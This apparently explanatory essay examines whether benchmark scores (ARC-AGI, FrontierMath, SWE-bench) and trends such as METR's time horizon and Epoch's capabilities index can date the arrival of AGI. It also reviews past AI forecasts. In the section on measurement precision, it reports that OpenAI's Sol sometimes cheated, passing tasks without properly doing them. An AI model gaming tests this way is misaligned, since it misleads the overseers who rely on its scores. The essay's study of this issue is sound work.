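ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI.

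| Benchmark | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.0% (OpenAI's own table, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | 0.5% (best model at launch, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model at launch, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first and last results in each row don't always come from the same test under the same conditions. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-2, reported in December 2025 that the top commercial model it had verified scored 37.6%. The best entry in its public contest scored 24% at only $0.20 per task. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the 50 original Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Astra's 97.6%, which ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* also reports, is for the corrected set. Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated,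 about 14 months after the tier's launch.

A system can also match a typical person long before it scores 100%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 task, because at least two members of the public solved each one. But between two and ten people tried each task, so on some tasks most people may have failed. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI estimates from records of people's games that the average human tester scored 48%.

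### A score that rises suddenly

ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula makes progress look more abrupt than it is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a system's score for a level it completes is:

(human actions / AI actions)²

A system gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than people. One that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score 25%, and one that used 1.26 times as many would score 63%, about the same as Astra. The organizers also planned to stop a system once it had used five times as many actions as people, and a level completed at that limit still scores 4%. The best model's score of 0.5% at launch therefore means that it failed to finish the great majority of levels.

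Such a score stays near zero while systems can't work out the games, then climbs quickly once they can. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading models instead usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. A forecast extrapolated from 0.5% would have been badly wrong, as would one extrapolated from the National Ignition Facility's energy gain in 2019.

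### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and the better-known 99.9%. The higher score came from a run with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember.

With the standard harness, a model has to write notes to itself to retain information. The other harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long conversations. Changing the harness affected scores more than changing the reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the other harness, 34 points more than its best score on the standard one.

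OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the record of the game grew longer. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

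Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison, between 7.8% and 62.7%, still shows a large improvement in a short time.

OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use, which makes sense for judging a product. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the standard harness. The lower score, from the standard harness, may be more informative about the distance to AGI, because a person starting a new job also has to decide what is worth remembering.

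### Training for the test

A system can get a high score because its developers trained it for that particular test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes an example from the technology company's own lab. Its researchers trained a tiny model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC puzzles. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip.

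In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and many people took this as a breakthrough towards general intelligence. Cognizant's small model has a similar score but can't write a sentence. A forecaster can therefore learn little from a score without knowing how the system achieved it. The small model's limits did show on the newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, where it solved only about 17% of the tasks.

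Private questions make this kind of training harder. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, gave private test sets more weight in its index. Its stated aim was to prevent gaming. But companies can still train on thousands of similar questions. Live Science reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores partly to heavy optimization of its prompts.

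### Faulty and leaked questions

Some benchmarks contain serious mistakes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects and uses automated tests to check solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could have scored as low as 84%.

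The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores without making them better programmers. The two faults distort the score in opposite directions, so a forecaster who saw a model stuck at 80% couldn't tell whether it still couldn't solve a fifth of the problems, had already reached the highest score the tests allowed, or had remembered some of the answers.

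FrontierMath had a similar issue. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems across all tiers. Correcting a benchmark makes its later scores more trustworthy but harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Leaving out the hard part

Even a flawless benchmark covers only what its designers can test. They usually need tasks that software can mark, and companies can use the same kind of marking to train their models. So the abilities that are easiest to measure may also improve fastest. If so, an average of many benchmarks will make AI look closer to AGI than it is.

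ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules, and they are also short. ARC Prize's human testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. A system that masters ten-minute games may still be unable to keep a three-month project on track, and its score doesn't show how much harder the project is.

ASCII.jp reports that Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software development among other things, despite its 97.6% on research-level mathematics. Most people would find the mathematics far harder, so a forecaster who ranked tasks by human difficulty would have expected Astra to reach a high score on Terminal-Bench first.

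### Are critics moving the criterion?

People who expect AGI soon often complain that critics change the criterion whenever a machine meets it. The complaint fairly describes what happened after Deep Blue won at chess, and Shannon had foreseen the possibility. If critics can always narrow what they mean by thinking, no achievement will count against their view.

Critics reply that each success reveals what the test left out. In 1958 nobody knew that fast search would be enough to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue showed that it was, and after that it was reasonable to think less of chess as a test. Continuing to treat a win at chess as proof of general intelligence would have been a version of the first-step fallacy.

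To tell which description fits a particular case, readers can check what the critics said before the machine succeeded. Minsky had played down the Turing test twelve years before Jones and Bergen's experiment, so his objection was not an excuse made after the fact. The same is true of ARC Prize, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI.

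Chollet's record is more mixed. In the 2019 paper that introduced ARC, he suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of examples, including tasks that normally take human-like intelligence. Cognizant's model has none of that flexibility. This doesn't refute his suggestion, because the model scored 76%, while two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. But it shows that a system can get most of the way to a human score without most of the ability Chollet expected.

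ARC Prize now describes its series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and replaces each benchmark as systems catch up. The gap seems to be closing faster. Systems took about five years to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and at most 18 months to reach 95% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% with the more generous harness in less than six months.

This is some evidence that it is getting harder to find short puzzles that people can solve and AI can't. It doesn't show how close AGI is, because how long a benchmark lasts also depends on how hard companies work on it and what kind of task its designers choose. Companies now spend far more than they did in 2019, and they pay close attention to ARC scores. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, which might last for years.

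### The sceptics' own markers

Sceptics have chosen milestones too, and AI has passed some of them quickly. In the spring of 2025, one sceptic predicted in an online post that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. The post gave more than a dozen reasons, the first being that the leading models did terribly on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark its designers had meant as a low bar.

At the time, one reader pointed out that the benchmark was only a few weeks old and that designers choose tasks because current models fail them. Another thought, roughly correctly, that models might suddenly become good at such puzzles within a generation or two, as had happened with other benchmarks.

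In October 2025 the same sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, and listed other tasks that language models couldn't do, including playing a newly released video game and making a new scientific discovery. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data cutoff. OpenAI also says Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

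The sceptic had never claimed that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would prove AGI. In the discussion of the first post, the author explained that a high score would show incremental progress, while several years of low scores would show that progress was slow. That is more than most people write down in advance. But if a low score is a reason to expect AGI later, a high score has to be a reason to expect it sooner. A forecast made before the result has to equal the average of the forecasts that would follow it:

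forecast now = p × forecast if passed + (1 − p) × forecast if failed

Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and would lower this to 5% if AI systems still failed ARC-AGI-2 after two years. A pass should raise the forecast to about 22% if the sceptic had thought it 30% likely, but only to about 10.6% if the sceptic had thought it 90% likely. Someone who expected ARC-AGI-2 to fall soon can therefore leave their forecast almost unchanged when it does, but should not have treated the low scores of early 2025 as important evidence.

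The case for long timelines is weaker than it was in 2025, but it hasn't collapsed. Most of it rested on expert opinion, slow progress in robotics, AI's small effect on productivity, and the view that AGI needs new scientific ideas. Astra's puzzle scores aren't direct evidence against any of these, but they weaken the claim that language models can't cope with unfamiliar problems, which was a major reason for thinking new ideas were necessary.

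The sceptic also proposed a much harder Turing test, which short puzzles and games can't replace. To pass, an AI system would have to work as a remote employee for three months, communicating by email and office chat, without its colleagues realizing it wasn't a person.

### Writing down the inference first

The dispute over moving criteria would be easier to settle if both sides named a milestone in advance and wrote down what they would conclude from it. They would have to specify who runs the test, which harness the system uses, how much it may spend and whether its developers may train on similar tasks. They would also need to set a deadline and give forecasts for both outcomes.

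Suppose, as an invented example, that a sceptic and an optimist choose the three-month office job, with a deadline at the end of 2028. Both use the same definition of AGI and give these probabilities:

| | AI passes by the end of 2028 | AGI by 2035, forecast now | AGI by 2035, if AI passes | AGI by 2035, if AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Optimist | 75% | 70% | 80% | 40% |

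Both sets of numbers fit the formula. The two forecasts start 60 percentage points apart. They will still be 50 points apart if AI passes and 35 points apart if it fails. One milestone therefore wouldn't bring the forecasters into agreement, even if both followed their own rules perfectly. They would need several, ideally some with early deadlines, so that each could find out whether the other was better at predicting which tasks AI would master next.

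## Can a measured trend stand in for milestones?

Forecasters may wait years for a single milestone, but every few months they can check a measurement that rises as new AI models come out. The best known is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take human experts. The time horizon has grown exponentially for years, so forecasters can extrapolate it, but the trend doesn't show how long the horizon has to be before a system counts as AGI.

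### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt them. A task's length is usually the average time taken by the people who succeed. AI systems then attempt each task several times, and software scores the results.

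AI systems usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the working time the task takes a human, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

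METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several ways to misread a time horizon. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. Nor does the AI have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next fault.

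The times are also for people new to the project. An employee who already knows the code might do the same work much faster.

### From three minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
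| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first four values come from METR (2026), which revised the estimates in January using a larger set of 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

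The value for Astra comes from a newer set that includes much longer tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. METR published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

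The doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. In METR's January figures, it was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on which tasks are used. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89.

The choice between these rates has already affected forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. She had started from the long-run rate and adjusted it upwards a little. Within two months she thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). A four-month doubling time, applied to the five hours she used for Opus 4.5, would have given nearly 50 hours.

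### A date needs an endpoint

If the trend continues, the wait until the horizon reaches a chosen length is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours. That takes about seven doublings, because 2⁷ is 128. The table gives the wait in years from March 2026 for three possible targets:

| Target | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
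|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

For a target of one year, changing the doubling time from 89 days to seven months delays the date by 2.4 years, from late 2027 to spring 2030. With a doubling time of four months, changing the target from one month to three years delays the date by only 1.7 years, although the target is 36 times as long. Changing the doubling time scales the whole wait, while a longer target only adds doublings at the end. An error in the target therefore shifts the date less when the trend is fast.

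Astra provides a rough check on the mid-2028 date in the middle of the table. If it had a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, it was 5.6 doublings short of a working year. At 3.6 months per doubling, its horizon would reach a working year in the spring of 2028, close to the table's date.

All these dates are for when AI will be able to do software tasks of a given length. They forecast AGI only if someone can explain why a system that can do those tasks would also match people across most cognitive work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this objection in 2025, when many readers took METR's study to mean that AGI was less than five years away. The essay concluded that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

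METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Suppose an ability that AGI needs is improving at the same rate as software engineering, but its horizon is 100 times shorter. It is then 6.6 doublings behind, or 2.2 years at four months per doubling. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but different horizons in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary interface. A forecast of AGI therefore depends heavily on which necessary ability is furthest behind.

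### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by starting with a goal closer to what METR measures. That goal is an automated coder that an AGI company would value more than all its human software engineers. The project's forecasters estimate what time horizon such a coder would need and how soon AI systems will reach it. They use the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time.

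*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) lowers the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. Dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new estimate of four months per doubling. His median date moved much further, from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because he had previously estimated 5.5 months per doubling. Cutting a month and a half from each of eleven doublings saves more than 16 months.

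The simple formula still gives a later date than Kokotajlo's mid-2028. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026, about eleven doublings short of a working year. At four months each, those doublings would take until autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's date therefore relies on more than extending the current trend. The project's model also allows for doublings to become quicker, because longer tasks may not keep getting harder at the same rate and because AI systems may speed up AI research.

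Eli Lifland, who works on the same forecasts, moved his median from early 2032 to mid 2030. The two colleagues use the same measurements and nearly the same doubling time (Lifland uses 4.5 months), but their medians are two years apart. The measurements can't show how long a horizon an automated coder needs, because no company has yet replaced its engineers with one.

Even this milestone isn't AGI, which the project forecasts separately and defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

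### titotal's critique

The project's earlier model supported *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. That June, the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the model.

One of titotal's main targets was the assumption that growth might be faster than exponential. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, then N doublings take:

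10 × d × (1 − 0.9ᴺ)

This total can never exceed 10 × d. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. Seven doublings take about 21 months. If the starting horizon were 1,000 times shorter, it would need ten more doublings, but these would add only about a year, compared with more than three years if every doubling took four months. Much of the forecast that appears to come from the measurements therefore comes from the assumption that each doubling is faster than the last. titotal thought the evidence for this assumption was weak and also criticized the model's fit to past data.

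The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but they defended the possibility of faster growth. An AI system that can do any task a person can do, however long, has no finite time horizon. An exponential never becomes infinite, so if such a system is possible, the trend must bend upwards at some point. They also argued that going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. And they thought people who have to make decisions about AI are better off with a rough forecast than none.

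This is a good argument that the trend will eventually bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Growth has since been faster than the seven-month rate, as the forecasters expected. But over a few years, a change from one steady rate to a faster one would look much the same as continuous acceleration, and would give later dates.

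The project published a new model at the end of 2025 and uses it for its 2026 forecasts. The new model is more elaborate, but someone still has to choose how quickly the doubling time shortens.

### How precise are the horizons?

METR's measurements become less reliable as AI improves. Its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there aren't enough failures to show where its limit is. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it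 had.

Scoring can matter even more. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. They differed in how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, meaning it got a passing score without properly doing the task. The horizon is longer if those runs count as successes than if they count as failures. The highest estimate is more than 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

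Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample. This would affect the horizons more than the trend. If the people in the sample took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be double what it should be, and a forecast would be one doubling time too early. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, which is possible, since METR mostly timed the short tasks and estimated the long ones.

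### Half the time isn't most of the time

Few employers would be satisfied with a worker who succeeded half the time. On METR's older task set, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine its logistic curve, which can then be extended to higher success rates:

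| Success rate | Longest task for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last two rows are only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate gives no information about reliable performance, and he considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI. METR replies to this kind of objection that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If the ratio between them stays constant, requiring more reliability delays the forecast date without changing the trend. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about 14 months if each doubling takes four months.

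This reply depends on the ratio staying constant outside METR's tests, and there is some evidence that it doesn't.

### Real work inside AI companies

The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

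METR's type of curve can turn these percentages into rough horizons. If the two groups of tasks are treated as three and six hours long, the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 54 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. A forecaster who extended the 50% trend would expect agents to take over research fairly soon, but one who extended the 80% trend would not. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points per month and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data.

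Naam's more careful estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is similar. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google's. Horizons predicted from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the gap is widening.

A constant 33-fold gap would be only five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. A widening gap is more serious, because the benchmark then gives the wrong rate as well as the wrong level. But success rates measured inside the companies could grow more slowly than the agents' ability, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as they improve. OpenAI acknowledges that task difficulty may rise in this way, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report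 on iXBT.

Most of METR's tasks also leave out things that make ordinary work difficult. Software must be able to score them, they don't involve working with anyone else, and a single mistake is rarely serious. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, systems judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If automating research requires this kind of judgement, it will take more than a longer horizon on tasks with checkable answers.

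### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure could avoid relying so heavily on software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, using a curve of this kind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Models don't all have to take the same tests, provided the tests overlap enough. When models saturate one benchmark, harder ones can continue the series, so saturation doesn't end the measurement the way it ended the usefulness of many AI milestones.

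Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's scale of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and iXBT reports a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. But no score on the scale is defined as AGI. Epoch set the units by assigning scores to reference models, including 150 to GPT-5, so a forecaster can predict a score of 200 in early 2029 without knowing what such a system could do.

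Converting the points into time horizons can give them a meaning. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's trend. But the conversion doesn't supply an endpoint, because someone still has to decide what horizon is long enough.

A single score can also hide differences between abilities. Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall and has a record 170 in mathematics, but it trails in software engineering, with 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A high score does not guarantee that a model can do a job, either. Epoch tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

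### Why the speed might change

Extending a trend is safer when people know what drives it. Farmer and Lafond's formula shows how the effect of an error in the estimated rate grows with the length of the forecast. The rate of AI progress may also have changed already.

METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time, but considered this very uncertain. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

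The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If AI is instead speeding up its own development, each improvement could make the next one quicker, and extending the trend in a straight line would give dates that are too late. If the cause is spending, progress should slow when companies can no longer increase their budgets so quickly. Gains from reinforcement learning could slow for a similar reason. Companies could expand it rapidly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses most of that power, it can't grow faster than the total. A forecaster can't tell from the past trend alone which of these will happen.

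### When a trend is enough

A continuous measure can replace intermediate milestones under two conditions. The goal must have a known position on the measure, as beating Kasparov did on the chess rating scale, and there must be good reason to expect the rate of progress to continue or change predictably. Forecasters still need a criterion for deciding when the goal has been reached.

For a narrow goal, METR's time horizon comes fairly close to standing in for milestones. A forecaster asking when AI will complete half of a set of week-long, automatically scored software tasks can define the goal in METR's own terms. The trend is harder to apply to the automated coder, because forecasters have to guess which horizon corresponds to it. It is harder still to apply to AGI, which includes abilities that METR's main trend doesn't measure.

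Researchers could check whether a longer horizon reliably leads to more useful work by comparing companies' success rates on real tasks with METR's measurements every few months, keeping the mix of tasks constant. If the ratio between the two stayed stable, even at 30 to one, forecasters could correct for it and keep using the trend.

Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a four-month doubling time gives a time horizon of about 540 hours, or more than three working months, by the end of 2027. If METR measured such a horizon while agents inside AI companies still couldn't reliably finish half-hour tasks from a fixed set of ordinary research work, that would show that the horizon can't stand in for milestones on the way to AGI. Forecasters would then have to find out which abilities were missing and how long those would take to develop.

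## How past forecasts of AI turned out

People have published forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and many of the forecast dates have passed. Forecasts of particular tasks, such as writing a school essay or winning at poker, are fairly easy to score. Most forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, because their dates are still in the future or people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A good record on tasks would make AGI dates more trustworthy only if skill at forecasting tasks carries over to forecasting AGI.

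### Ninety-five dates for AGI

Armstrong and Sotala worked from a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like AGI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median of a group of experts' answers. If a predictor gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

Reducing each prediction to a single year makes the predictions easy to compare, but it discards what people said about their uncertainty. Someone who expected AGI between 2020 and 2100 would count the same as someone who was sure of 2060.

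The predicted dates varied widely and often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions. A cynical explanation is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but late enough that nobody will check the prediction during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

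Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predicted much the same dates as everyone else, was based on a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. One column listed how each person had arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 predictions with that entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error and said that publishing the data had made it possible to find.

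Armstrong then compared the predictions again, this time by the kind of person who made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the other groups, perhaps partly because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which group was right.

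By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions of AGI's arrival had passed, and all 15 had failed. These failures don't show that the forecasters were bad as a group, because any prediction whose date passes before AGI exists must be wrong. If AGI arrives in 2040 and people's guesses are spread evenly on both sides of that year, anyone who checks in 2012 will find that every date already past was too early.

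The 95 predictions are also a narrow sample. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that about 70% of a similar collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The dates may therefore cluster partly because people repeated each other.

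### A poll from 1972

A poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973 avoids some of these problems, because it includes people who might never have volunteered a prediction. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that they were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

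These answers were much more cautious than Simon and Newell's public predictions. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that 63 people answered, while the collection behind Armstrong and Sotala's paper contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The median answer was 50 years away, longer than in almost all later surveys. So the field's reputation for wild early optimism may owe a lot to a few famous statements.

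The median forecast in 1972 was that AGI would take 50 years, which meant 2022. By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, AGI still hadn't arrived three years after that date, so the correct answer was "more than 50 years." But Chen and colleagues think leading language models already have human-level intelligence. By their standard, "50 years" was off by only a few years, which would be remarkably accurate for such a long-range forecast.

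Even a correct answer of "more than 50 years" deserves limited credit because, as MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, observed in 2013, it covers everything from several decades to thousands of years. Muehlhauser's 2016 forecast deserves limited credit for the same reason. He was confident that AI would take more than ten years to match typical workers in 95% of occupations. He was right, but his forecast was as compatible with arrival in the 2140s as in the 2040s.

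### The 32 tasks

Forecasts of particular tasks are a fairer test because they can turn out too early or too late. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. Thirteen guessed too early, one correctly guessed 1997, and 29 guessed too late or said it would never happen, according to MIRI. Chess ratings had been rising steadily for two decades, and people who extended the trend did better than most of these specialists.

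The largest test of this kind comes from 2016, when Grace surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and she repeated the questions with a new group in 2022. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published both sets of median dates in June 2023 along with his judgement of which tasks AI had done. These are some of them:

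| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached by mid-2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
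| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | No |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | No |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | No |

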